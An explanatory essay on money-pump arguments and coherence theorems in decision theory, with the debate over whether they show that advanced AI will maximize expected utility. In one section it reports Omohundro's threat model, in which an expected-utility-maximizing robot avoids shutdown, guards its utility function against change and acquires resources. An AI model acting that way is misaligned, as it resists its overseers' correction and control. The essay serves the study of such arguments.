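# Coherence theorems and money-pump arguments: what can be proved about rational agents and expected utility

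## What is a money pump, and what would a coherence theorem have to say?

A money pump is a sequence of choices in which an agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance every choice it would face. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. In the simplest pump, the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with A. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and a penny, and it accepts because it prefers C to A. It then pays a second penny to trade C for B, and a third to trade B for A. It now has A again but is three cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the same trades.

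Money pumps are a topic in decision theory, the study of how agents choose and how they ought to choose. The field's standard theory, expected utility theory, describes an agent that ranks its options as if it had assigned each outcome a number and averaged those numbers, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. Philosophers and economists have long used money pumps to argue that a rational agent's preferences must fit this description. Some writers on AI risk go further. They claim that theorems show every agent that doesn't fit the description to be vulnerable to losses from money pumps, and they conclude that advanced AI systems will come to fit it. Their critics reply that no such theorem exists.

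Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, traces the first published example to a 1955 article by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, and the term itself to 1965. In his retelling, a university dean has three contracts to offer a candidate: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate takes the more prestigious post when the difference in pay is $500 and the better-paid post when the difference is $1,000. These preferences are understandable but cyclic, since the candidate prefers full to associate professor, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. The dean charges $20 per exchange, so after three exchanges the candidate has the original contract and $60 less.

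The pump works only if the candidate prefers each contract by some margin. Someone who preferred the associate post but would not give up a cent for it would refuse the dean's offer. Gustafsson therefore assumes that an agent who strictly prefers one thing to another would also prefer some slightly worse version of the first to the second.

### Lotteries and the four axioms

Most choices have uncertain results, so the theory represents options as lotteries, which are probability distributions over finitely many outcomes. A coin toss for ten dollars is a lottery, and so is ten dollars for certain, which has one outcome with probability 1. The basic relation is weak preference, written X ≿ Y, which means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. Three other attitudes are defined in terms of it.

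- Strict preference, X ≻ Y: X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not.
- Indifference, X ∼ Y: both X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X hold.
- A preferential gap, X ∥ Y: neither holds.

Preferences have an expected utility representation if some function u, which gives each outcome o a real number, satisfies the following condition for all lotteries X and Y:

X ≿ Y if and only if Σ p_X(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) · u(o)

Here p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery X, and each sum runs over the outcomes. The definition does not require the agent to calculate or store u. If u represents the preferences, so does the function you get by doubling every utility or adding a million to each.

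A lottery's prizes can be other lotteries. The mixture pX + (1−p)Z gives lottery X with probability p and lottery Z otherwise. Let X be a fair coin toss between $10 and nothing, let Z be $4 for certain, and let p be 0.6. The mixture then pays $10 with probability 0.3, nothing with probability 0.3, and $4 with probability 0.4.

The four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose book on the subject appeared in 1944, are conditions on ≿ that apply to all lotteries X, Y and Z.

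- Completeness: X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. The agent can rank any two lotteries, ties included.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, keeps their order.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z.

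The coin toss illustrates independence. If an agent's utility equals the number of dollars, X has an expected utility of 5, and Y, a certain $3, has 3. Mixing each with the certain $4 as before gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6 for X and 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4 for Y. The $4 adds 1.6 to both, so X still ranks above Y. For continuity, let X be a dollar, Y nothing and Z death. The axiom requires the agent to accept some nonzero chance of death to get the dollar, so an agent that would refuse every such chance, however small, violates it.

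By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they have an expected utility representation. Such a representation guarantees completeness because it matches the agent's ranking of options to the order of their expected utilities, and of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other. An agent with even one preferential gap therefore has no expected utility representation.

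### Preferential gaps

An agent that strictly prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them, or it may have a gap. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley distinguishes the two by sweetening and souring, which means making one option slightly better or slightly worse and checking whether the agent now has a preference. Suppose an agent has no preference between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills. If a bill is added to the first pot, the agent prefers the first. If a bill is removed from the first pot instead, it prefers the second. When every such change creates a preference, the agent was indifferent between the original options.

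Now suppose the choice is between a Fabergé egg and the agent's long-lost wedding album. Again the agent may have no preference, and it may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg, because a dollar does little to settle how the egg compares with the album. This is called a preferential gap, and it cannot be indifference if the agent's preferences are transitive. The agent strictly prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. If it were also indifferent between the egg and the album, it would have to prefer the egg with a dollar to the album, and it does not.

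Gustafsson points out that the distinction between gaps and indifference would not matter without some test of this sort. One could take an agent that fits expected utility theory and relabel all its indifferences as gaps, and the resulting agent would be no easier to exploit. He therefore stipulates that a real gap survives at least some sourings, and he treats the agent as indifferent between two options if every souring breaks the tie. He also cites a case from the economist Robert Aumann in which the gap involves a lottery. An agent prefers cocoa to a gamble between coffee and tea if coffee is very likely, and prefers the gamble if coffee is unlikely. There need not be an exact probability at which the preference switches, because the agent may have no ranking of the two options over a range of probabilities.

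An agent that always chooses something may still have incomplete preferences. Completeness would follow if we said that an agent prefers X to Y when it always takes X, prefers Y to X when it always takes Y, and is indifferent when it sometimes takes each. But sometimes taking each need not mean indifference. Suppose an agent tosses a coin between the egg and the album, tosses a coin between the egg with a dollar and the album, and always takes the egg with a dollar over the egg alone. If we call the first two cases indifference, the strict preference in the third violates transitivity. If we call them gaps in the agent's preferences, we can account for the same choices and keep transitivity. Anyone who wants completeness as an axiom therefore needs a reason to think that every small improvement will break every tie.

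Finding a money pump for completeness matters because Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms all assume that preferences are complete. His pump for independence also assumes transitivity, and his argument for continuity, which he concedes is only almost a money pump, also assumes both transitivity and independence.

### Dominated strategies, and two kinds of pump

A money pump leaves the agent worse off by its own standards, and the loss need not be in money. The general term for a strategy with this result is a "dominated strategy." One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky 2017) gives an example with fruit. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She finishes with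 5 apples and 1 orange. If she had refused every trade, she would have had three more apples and the same number of oranges. Her trades were a mistake however she values oranges against apples, provided she prefers more apples to fewer.

A bad result counts against an agent's preferences only if the agent knew which offers were coming, because losing to a trader who holds back information is no sign of a defect. The pump at the start of this section fails against an agent that knows all three offers, since the agent can reason backwards from the last. It would accept the third offer if it got that far, and so return to A three cents poorer. Accepting the second offer would therefore mean going back to A at a loss, and the agent refuses because it would rather keep C. It therefore buys C for a penny at the first offer and stops there, with something it prefers to what it had. *Money-Pump Arguments*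 answers with a different order of offers, in which the agent pays at the first step because it foresees what it would do later.

Gustafsson also distinguishes forcing from non-forcing pumps. In a forcing pump, rationality requires the agent, given its preferences, to go along at every step. In a non-forcing pump, no step is irrational, but the agent could just as rationally have declined at least one of them. The pump against incomplete preferences, in which an agent swaps the egg with a dollar for the album and then the album for the bare egg, is usually read as non-forcing, because the agent's preferences permit each swap but don't require it. Gustafsson grants that such a pump is a poor way to make money, since the agent may keep the album after the first swap, leaving the trader with only an ordinary exchange.

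Whether a pump is forcing also depends on the agent's choice rule, which determines the options it may pick given its preferences and perhaps its past choices. The opening pump forces an agent that treats each offer as the only one it will get, since every swap brings something it strictly prefers. An agent with the same preferences and some foresight stops trading after the first swap.

### The claim about advanced AI

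Thornley uses "coherence theorem" for a theorem to the effect that, "unless an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility", it "is liable to pursue strategies that are dominated by some other available strategy". He sets out the argument that rests on such theorems in three steps:

1. There are coherence theorems.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
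3. Therefore sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist working on self-improving software, made an early version of the case in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). He defined a vulnerability as something that uses up an agent's resources without benefiting it, and offered a derivation meant to show that only a "rational economic agent" has none. His example is a man who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Francisco to Palo Alto, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so spends his time and fuel driving round the bay. Omohundro argued that evolution removes only the weaknesses that an animal's surroundings happen to expose, and gave the example of a bird he had watched attack its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. He expected a machine able to inspect and rewrite itself to look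 for weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet, and to have a reason to remove them.

Omohundro considered this urgent because of the behaviour he expected to follow. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a robot built to play chess. If it maximizes expected utility and its utility is the number of games it wins, it will try to avoid being switched off, because it could then win no more games. It will also protect its utility function from changes and try to acquire resources. The robot would do this even if its designers had no malicious intent. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) expected these tendencies in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless something explicitly counteracts them.

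Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on AI risk since the early 2000s, gave the claim its best-known form. Asked how anyone could know that an AI nobody had yet seen would reason with probabilities and utilities, he answered that a large family of coherence theorems all point to that structure. He added that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but thought that a sufficiently powerful machine might still look coherent to humans because they would be unable to spot its mistakes. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales credits both men with inspiring the argument and notes that it would predict how very capable systems will behave from a surprisingly simple line of reasoning.

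The forecast requires more of money pumps than philosophers usually do. Gustafsson wants to show that certain preferences are irrational, which does not depend on whether anyone will ever meet the trader. *Money-Pump Arguments* explicitly disclaims any attempt to show that acyclic preferences are useful to have. Step 2 is a prediction about machines, so it needs some process that actually removes dominated strategies, such as training, competition or self-modification.

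Step 1 is a mathematical claim about every agent: if an agent is not liable to pursue dominated strategies, its preferences have an expected utility representation. A proof must therefore derive completeness rather than assume it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about strategies. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. A single agent that has no expected utility representation and is never liable to pursue a dominated strategy would refute the claim. The word "liable" is imprecise, because an agent might lose in a non-forcing pump but will lose in a forcing one. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a later essay, replaces the wording with a more exact claim about strategies in games and offers a proof that this claim is false in general.

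Some readers thought the title of Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* was unfair. One commenter said that you could equally claim there are no voting impossibility theorems by doubting the assumptions of Kenneth Arrow's theorem, the best-known of them. The objection to the title is partly right, because a theorem with doubtful assumptions is still a theorem. But it does not justify step 1, which states the conclusion for all agents and omits the assumption of completeness.

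A proof assistant can help with disagreements over what a theorem assumes. It is a program, such as Lean or Isabelle, in which a mathematician writes definitions, assumptions, a statement and a proof in a formal language. The program accepts the proof only if each step follows by its logical rules from what comes before. Acceptance establishes the statement exactly as written, under the definitions as written. If a file defines an agent's preferences by a real-valued function, every agent in that file has complete preferences by definition. Even a correct proof about all of them doesn't apply to the agent with the egg and the album, whose preferences are incomplete.

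## What do the theorems cited as coherence theorems prove?

Writers who claim that coherence theorems exist usually cite one or more of six results. All six are correct, but none shows that an agent without an expected utility representation is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. Four are not about strategies or losses. The Dutch book theorem is about losses but restricts only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it links domination to expected utility, but it assumes a numerical payoff for every policy, which is much of what the argument about AI needs to prove.

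Part of the disagreement is over what "coherence theorem" means. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry on the website for which Yudkowsky wrote his essay on consistent utilities, uses the term for two kinds of result. Some show that an agent whose behaviour fits no consistent ordering of outcomes must be executing dominated strategies. Others show that beliefs or decisions with certain properties correspond to a particular mathematical structure. Every result in the table below fits this usage, but none fits Thornley's narrower definition.

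| Theorem | Assumptions | Conclusion | Does it involve a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries with known probabilities satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity | The preferences have an expected utility representation | No |
| Savage | Preferences over acts with uncertain results are complete and transitive and satisfy further axioms | A probability function and a utility function together represent the preferences | No |
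| Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences over propositions are complete and transitive and satisfy further axioms | A probability function and a utility function together represent the preferences | No |
| Cox | Degrees of belief are real numbers that combine in certain regular ways | The degrees can be rescaled into probabilities | No |
| Dutch book theorem and converse | The agent will buy or sell any bet at the price its degree of belief fixes | Some set of bets guarantees a loss if and only if the degrees of belief violate the probability axioms | Yes, through beliefs only |
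| Complete class theorem (finitely many states and policies) | Every policy has a real-valued payoff in every state, and the agent may randomize | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected payoff for some probability distribution that gives every state a probability above 0 | Yes |

### Theorems without a loss

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes that the probabilities in each lottery are known, as they are in roulette but not in most decisions. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a theorem that derives the probabilities as well as the utilities. His agent ranks acts, each of which has a result in every possible state of the world. Taking an umbrella, for example, keeps you dry if it rains and burdens you if it doesn't. Suppose the agent would rather win $100 if it rains than win $100 if it stays dry. Savage takes this to mean that the agent considers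 rain more probable. If the agent's whole ranking satisfies his axioms, a single probability function and a utility function represent it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the term, this means that the agent weakly prefers act f to act g exactly when f has at least as much expected utility. Savage's first axiom is that the ranking is complete and transitive.

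The mathematician Ethan Bolker and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey worked with propositions instead of acts and states. "It rains" and "I take the umbrella" are both propositions, so the agent ranks its own actions in the same list as everything else. The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition is true. One axiom requires that "A or B", where A and B cannot both be true, ranks between A and B. The axioms again include completeness and transitivity.

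Cox's theorem, from the physicist Richard Cox, is about degrees of belief, not preferences. It assumes, among other things, that the degree of belief in "not A" depends only on the degree of belief in A, and that the degree of belief in "A and B" depends only on the degrees of belief in A and in B given A. Under these and some technical conditions, we can rescale the degrees so that they follow the rules of probability. An agent could satisfy all of these conditions and still have cyclic preferences, such as preferring apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples.

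None of these theorems supports a forecast about AI without a separate argument that violating the axioms makes an agent worse off. Gustafsson tries to give such an argument for each von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom, but his money pumps rely on further assumptions about how agents choose.

### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose an agent has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it won't. If its credences set the prices it will pay, it will buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for 60 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't for another 60 cents. Exactly one ticket wins, so the agent spends $1.20, gets back $1, and loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

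By the Dutch book theorem, if an agent's credences violate the probability axioms, a bookmaker can construct a set of bets, each at a price the agent considers fair, that together lose the agent money in every possible case. The converse is that no such set exists if the credences satisfy the axioms. The proof is short when there are finitely many possibilities. Each bet has an expected gain of zero according to the agent's credences, so any collection of the bets does too. A collection that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected gain, so there can be no such collection.

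A related result covers learning. An agent conditionalizes if, on learning E, it sets its credence in A to its previous credence in A given E. An agent that plans to update in some other way can be led to accept a series of bets, some before the evidence arrives and some after, that together guarantee a net loss.

The Dutch book theorems show that an agent whose credences violate the rules of probability, and who bets according to them, can be sold a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But these theorems constrain only what the agent believes. An agent whose credences follow every rule of probability can still have a preferential gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, neither preferring one to the other nor being indifferent between them.

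The theorem also assumes that the agent has a single price for each bet, at which it will either buy or sell. Suppose an agent pays at most 40 cents for either weather ticket and sells either one for no less than 60. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets receives at most 80 cents and owes it a dollar, and one who buys both pays at least $1.20 and collects a dollar. The bookmaker therefore cannot guarantee a profit, even though the agent has no single credence in rain. The single-price assumption is close to completeness restated in terms of prices, since it means that the agent prefers either buying or selling each bet at every price except the one where it is indifferent.

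### The complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald studied procedures for making decisions from data. A procedure's risk is its expected loss in a given state of the world. The statistician doesn't know the state, which might be the true effect of a drug. A Bayes solution is a procedure that minimizes average risk under some prior, which is a probability distribution over the states. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved that under weak conditions, for every procedure that isn't a Bayes solution, there is a Bayes solution that does at least as well in every state. Statisticians call a class "complete" when every procedure outside it has a superior inside it. This sense of the word is unrelated to the completeness axiom.

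The theorem is easiest to state for finitely many states and policies. A policy is a full plan for what to do on each possible observation. Suppose there are two states and three policies, with these payoffs in utility:

- Policy 1: (4, 0), which is 4 in the first state and 0 in the second.
- Policy 2: (0, 4).
- Policy 3: (1, 1).

Neither of the other policies dominates policy 3, since each pays less than policy 3 in one state. But an agent can toss a fair coin to choose between policies 1 and 2, which gives an expected payoff of 2 in each state, so the mixture dominates policy 3. Policy 3 is also not the best choice under any prior. If the first state has probability p, the three policies have expected payoffs of 4p, 4(1 − p) and 1, and for every p at least one of the first two is 2 or more. If the agent couldn't randomize, policy 3 would be undominated but still not optimal under any prior,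 so the theorem requires that agents can randomize.

If policy 3 pays (3, 3) instead of (1, 1), nothing dominates it. With equal odds, its expected payoff is 3, compared with 2 for each of policies 1 and 2. It is optimal for every p between 1/4 and 3/4.

In general, suppose there are n states. A policy's payoffs form a vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ). Let V be the set of payoff vectors of all policies, including randomized ones. A vector y dominates x if yᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every state i and yᵢ > xᵢ for at least one.

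**Complete class theorem (finite case).** A vector x in V is undominated if and only if there are probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, all greater than 0 and summing to 1, such that Σ pᵢxᵢ ≥ Σ pᵢyᵢ for every y in V.

One direction has a short proof. Suppose x maximizes expected payoff for such a p, and some y in V dominates x. Then the sum Σ pᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ) has no negative terms and at least one positive term, so y has a higher expected payoff than x. This contradicts the assumption that x maximizes expected payoff.

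The other direction uses geometry. Suppose x is undominated, and write p·x for Σ pᵢxᵢ.

1. V is convex, which means that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. This is because a random choice between two randomized policies is itself a randomized policy.
2. Let B be the set of vectors that exceed x in every coordinate. B is convex too, and it has no point in common with V, because any such point would dominate x.
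3. By the separating hyperplane theorem, two convex sets with no common point lie on opposite sides of some hyperplane, which in two dimensions is a line. If p is a vector perpendicular to this hyperplane, pointing towards B, then p·y ≤ p·z for every y in V and z in B.
4. No coordinate of p is negative. The coordinates of z can be as large as we like, so a negative pᵢ would let p·z fall below any bound. Dividing p by the sum of its coordinates turns it into a probability distribution.
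5. B has points as close to x as we like, so p·y ≤ p·x for every y in V. Therefore x maximizes expected payoff under p.

In the example, the line x₁ + x₂ = 6 passes through (3, 3). No policy has payoffs that sum to more than 6, but the coordinates of any vector that exceeds (3, 3) in both coordinates must sum to more than 6. Scaling the perpendicular vector (1, 1) so that its coordinates sum to 1 gives the prior (1/2, 1/2).

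The five steps allow a prior that gives some state probability 0, and an agent with such a prior may accept a dominated policy. For example, an agent certain of the first state would be indifferent between (4, 0) and (4, 1). If there are only finitely many policies, the prior can be chosen to give every state positive probability, because V is then a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Let D be the set of all vectors t(y − x) with y in V and t ≥ 0, which are the directions in which one can move from x within V, scaled to any length. Because V is a polytope, D includes its own boundary. Since x is undominated, D has no point in common with the set T of vectors that have no negative coordinate and whose coordinates sum to 1. A hyperplane can therefore strictly separate D from T, and its normal vector p can be chosen so that p·d ≤ 0 for every d in D and p·t > 0 for every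 t in T. The vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere belongs to T, so every pᵢ is positive. The appendix to *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) uses the same fact about polytopes, with players in a game in place of states.

The exact match can fail when there are infinitely many policies. Let V be a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The point (1, 0) is undominated, because no other point on the disc has a first coordinate as high as 1. But the only tangent to the disc there is vertical, and its perpendicular gives the second state probability 0. In *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) studied the same geometry in welfare economics, where the coordinates are people's utilities and p gives each person's weight. They proved that in any closed convex set the undominated points are those that survive a finite series of maximizations.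 The first round keeps the best points under one set of weights, the next keeps the best of those under another set, and so on, with positive weights for everyone in the last round. For a polytope, a single round with positive weights is enough.

Statisticians usually accept the weaker conclusion. Chaganty (1986), in *On The Elementary Theorems of Decision Theory*, states that with finitely many states, every undominated rule is optimal for some prior, though that prior may give some states probability zero. This holds whatever the shape of the convex set of risk vectors. To show that every other rule is dominated by an undominated one, he needs the set to have a lower boundary and to contain it. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) gives a version for some infinite sets of states.

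### What the payoffs already assume

The theorem derives a prior without assuming that the agent has one, which is an advantage over the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, where probabilities are given. But it assumes that payoffs are real numbers, so the agent can rank any two policies within each state. An agent that cannot rank the egg against the album cannot represent its preferences by giving each a single number as its payoff.

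In its treatment of randomization, the theorem also assumes expected utility theory for gambles with known odds. It counts the coin toss between 4 and 0 as 2 because that is the average utility. The theorem therefore only extends expected utility theory to states whose odds are not given.

The priors that make a policy optimal also depend on how utilities in different states compare. If we double all the payoffs in the first state, the three policies give (8, 0), (0, 4) and (6, 3). This doesn't change which policies are dominated, but policy 3 is now optimal when the first state's probability is between 1/7 and 3/5, instead of between 1/4 and 3/4. The theorem therefore shows that an undominated agent acts as if it had one of these priors, but it doesn't show what the agent actually believes about the states.

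### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Thornley

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky described his demonstrations with fruit and trades as simplified and named Cox's theorem and the complete class theorem as the professional-grade versions. Thornley replied in 2023 that the complete class theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. Yudkowsky answered in the comments that he would supply these axioms himself, using money pumps. For transitivity, he would charge an agent with cyclic preferences a penny per trade until it held its original good again. For completeness, he would swap any two goods the agent could not compare in whichever direction helped to complete a cycle, and he did not expect an agent without a preference to object. He said that these pumps and the complete class theorem together gave at least one coherence theorem, and that this was enough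 to refute Thornley's title.

Thornley objected that the penny trades rule out only cycles of strict preference, while transitivity requires more. Thornley also argued that an agent with gaps in its preferences does have grounds to object to a swap that would leave it with something worse than an option it had already turned down.

Yudkowsky then asked how any of this avoids the theorem's conclusion, since in his view the question is whether an agent is dominated, not whether a utility function represents it. He wrote that one could always point at a rock and say the theorem doesn't apply because a rock has no preferences. He wanted an example of something powerful and able to steer the future that could not be viewed as Bayesian and was not dominated. He also asked Thornley to describe what it would do in response to a couple of different sense inputs.

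Thornley pointed out that a rock is a poor example of incompleteness, because one can describe it as indifferent between all options. He asked Yudkowsky to imagine instead an agent, however powerful, that prefers A to a slightly worse A⁻ and has a gap between each of these and B. He then went through the proof. Without completeness, the agent has no real-valued utility function, so no vector of real numbers describes its policy. The proof gets a prior from a hyperplane that separates such a vector from the vectors that would beat it, so without the vector it gives no prior.

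Thornley is right about the proof and could have gone further. Completeness and transitivity together would still not be enough to derive the payoff vectors. An agent that won't accept any chance of death, however small, to gain a dollar may have complete and transitive preferences, but no real-valued utility function ranks its gambles by their average utility. Yudkowsky's money pumps would also have to establish continuity and independence.

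But the failure of one proof doesn't show that the agent is undominated, so Yudkowsky's request for a concrete case was reasonable. The egg and the album provide one. Suppose an agent will see a red or a green light. If the light is red, it can take the egg or the album. If the light is green, it can take the egg with a dollar or the album. It plans to take the egg on red and the album on green. No utility function gives this plan, because the egg would have to be worth at least as much as the album, and the album at least as much as the egg with a dollar. But the agent has no preference between the egg and the album, or between the egg with a dollar and the album, so no other plan is better under one light and at least as good under the other. If we compare plans state by state, as the complete class theorem does, this agent is incoherent but undominated.

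Yudkowsky's side can answer this if the agent knows the odds. If red and green are equally likely, the plan gives a 50% chance of the egg and a 50% chance of the album. Reversing both choices gives a 50% chance of the egg plus a dollar and a 50% chance of the album, which is better by the independence axiom. The agent is therefore dominated if plans are evaluated as lotteries, but not if results are compared under each light separately. An agent with gaps in its preferences can also evaluate plans as lotteries, and if it does, it will reject the original plan.

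Other participants disagreed about what should count as a loss. One argued that an agent is also dominated when it forgoes free money, even if no one pumps money out of it. Another replied that an agent with no ranking of an apple against a banana need not forgo much, since it can still trade the apple for a banana and $10,000. Someone also suggested that Thornley's agent is barely different from an expected utility maximizer. Thornley agreed for an agent with one gap in its preferences, but noted that an agent can have any number of gaps and may then behave quite differently.

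### Omohundro's derivation

Omohundro had earlier tried to prove directly what the argument about AI needs. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he argued that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. In an appendix, he set out to derive the expected utility theorem from an absence of vulnerabilities, without assuming the axioms. Thornley, who thinks the claim about exploitation probably originated in this paper, finds two gaps in the derivation.

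A pump of the San Francisco and Berkeley kind shows at most that strict preferences must be acyclic, meaning that they don't run in a circle. According to Thornley, Omohundro mistook this for transitivity and then assumed that any transitive relation puts all the options in a single order. Both steps are mistaken. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C but doesn't rank A against C has acyclic preferences that aren't transitive. And the agent choosing among the egg, the egg with a dollar and the album can have preferences that are transitive but incomplete, because it doesn't rank the album against either of the others.

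A commenter on Thornley's essay gave an example of what a correct proof of this type can establish. Suppose that for any two possible worlds v and w, an agent would pay A(v, w) to move from v to w, and that no round trip costs it a positive total. Then if A(v, w) and A(w, x) are both positive, A(x, v) must be negative, because otherwise the trip from v to w to x and back to v would cost the agent a positive total. The proof assumes that the agent cannot be exploited and reaches a substantive conclusion about its preferences. Thornley accepted it as a theorem but replied that its conclusion is only acyclicity. The commenter had already granted that the setup implicitly assumes completeness, since A assigns a number to every pair of worlds.

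The other gap in Omohundro's derivation is that it omits continuity, although no agent that violates continuity has an expected utility representation. His argument about gambles with known odds is very brief, and he described it as a simpler variant of one by the economist Jerry Green. In *"Making Book Against Oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, Green (1987) considered a person who holds a gamble over wealth. Part of the uncertainty resolves, and someone then offers a new gamble in exchange for what remains. By accepting a series of such offers, the person can end up with a distribution of wealth that is plainly worse than the original. Green asked what a person's preferences must be like to prevent this, and how the answer relates to the independence axiom. But as Thornley points out, Green assumed all the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including completeness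 and continuity, and claimed to give the case for independence only "a qualified bolstering".

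## Can an agent with incomplete preferences be money-pumped?

None of the cited theorems derives completeness, so the claim about coherence theorems requires a money pump that works against agents with preferential gaps. Whether such a pump works depends on the agent's choice rule. An agent that considers only the options still ahead of it can lose, and under some further assumptions it must. An agent that also considers the options it has already turned down can avoid every such loss without ever having to choose against its preferences.

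### The souring pump

The pump with the egg and the album has two steps, and Thornley credits it to the philosopher Ruth Chang. A is the Fabergé egg with a dollar, A⁻ is the egg alone, and B is the wedding album. The agent prefers A to A⁻ and has a preferential gap between B and both A and A⁻. It starts with A and knows in advance what it will be offered at each step.

- Node 1: keep A, which ends the trading, or swap A for B.
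- Node 2, which the agent reaches only by swapping: keep B, or swap B for A⁻.

This pump is non-forcing. The agent prefers neither A to B nor B to A⁻, so it may make both swaps and lose a dollar, but it may also keep A or stop after swapping to B.

At node 1, an agent that looks ahead can work out that swapping leads to B or A⁻, but it can't predict from its preferences which of the two it will take. An agent with transitive preferences that was indifferent between A and B could predict this, because it would prefer B to A⁻ and so would refuse the second swap.

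### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

Gustafsson uses this pump as the first stage of an argument that gaps are irrational. He asks which of the two swaps is the mistake.

1. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free, so making both swaps is irrational.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one choice in the sequence is irrational. Otherwise the agent would have gone wrong without going wrong at any particular moment.
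3. What is rational at a node depends only on the options the agent can still reach from there. At node 2 it can no longer reach A, and it has no preference between B and A⁻, so the second swap is not irrational. Gustafsson calls this principle Decision-Tree Separability.
4. The first swap must therefore be the irrational one. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent in fact does later, so the first swap is irrational even if the agent then keeps the album.

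Under the resulting rule of precaution, an agent should not give up X for a later choice between Y and a slightly worse version of X unless it prefers Y to that worse version. An agent that follows this rule keeps A in the souring pump, so it loses nothing.

Gustafsson then builds a longer pump that exploits the precaution. Let A⁻⁻ be slightly worse than A⁻, and B⁻ slightly worse than B. Suppose the agent has a gap between every version of A and every version of B. The agent starts with A and receives up to four offers, and trading ends as soon as it accepts one.

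- Node 1: swap A for A⁻.
- Node 2: swap A for A⁻⁻.
- Node 3: swap A for B.
- Node 4: swap A for B⁻, or keep A for good.

At node 4 the agent might take either A or B⁻. Declining B at node 3 could therefore leave it with B⁻, which is worse than B, and could not lead to anything it prefers to B. By Precaution, it accepts B at node 3. Node 2 is therefore in effect a choice between A⁻⁻ and B, and because of the gap the agent might take either. Declining A⁻ at node 1 could therefore leave it with A⁻⁻, which is worse than A⁻, and could not lead to anything it prefers to A⁻. So, again by Precaution, it accepts A⁻ at node 1. It has paid for A, which it could have kept for free by declining all four offers.

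Unlike the souring pump, this one is forcing, because the agent's preferences and the rule of precaution together require it to accept the first offer. If small differences in money don't close the gaps, the exploiter can add rounds at the start with larger and larger payments, until the agent pays a ruinous sum to avoid the remaining rounds.

Gustafsson assumes only that the agent is rational, and trusts itself to be, at nodes it can reach without a mistake, because one might object that it could reach the later nodes only by making a mistake and has no reason to trust its judgement there. If it could reach nodes 2, 3 and 4 without a mistake, the reasoning above would show that declining B at node 3 is a mistake, so it could not reach node 4 without one after all. If it could reach only nodes 2 and 3, it would take B at node 3 and might take A⁻⁻ at node 2, which would make declining A⁻ at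 node 1 a mistake. If it could reach only node 2, going on from there would be a mistake, so it would accept A⁻⁻, and declining A⁻ at node 1 would again be a mistake. In every case, the agent has to accept the first offer.

The argument works only if the gaps remain when either option is made slightly worse. If making the album slightly worse were enough for the agent to prefer A, it would keep A at node 4, and the reasoning that leads it to pay at node 1 would fail at the first step. Gustafsson assumes that if a gap remains after a small loss to one option, it also remains after some small loss to the other, since the difficulty of comparing two things should affect both alike. He also assumes that preferences are irrational if they force the agent to violate a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation.

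Gustafsson argues that a preference is a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, so completeness doesn't require an agent to have already formed an opinion about every possible pair. The agent needs only a method for arriving at a ranking, just as a calculator can work out sums it hasn't stored.

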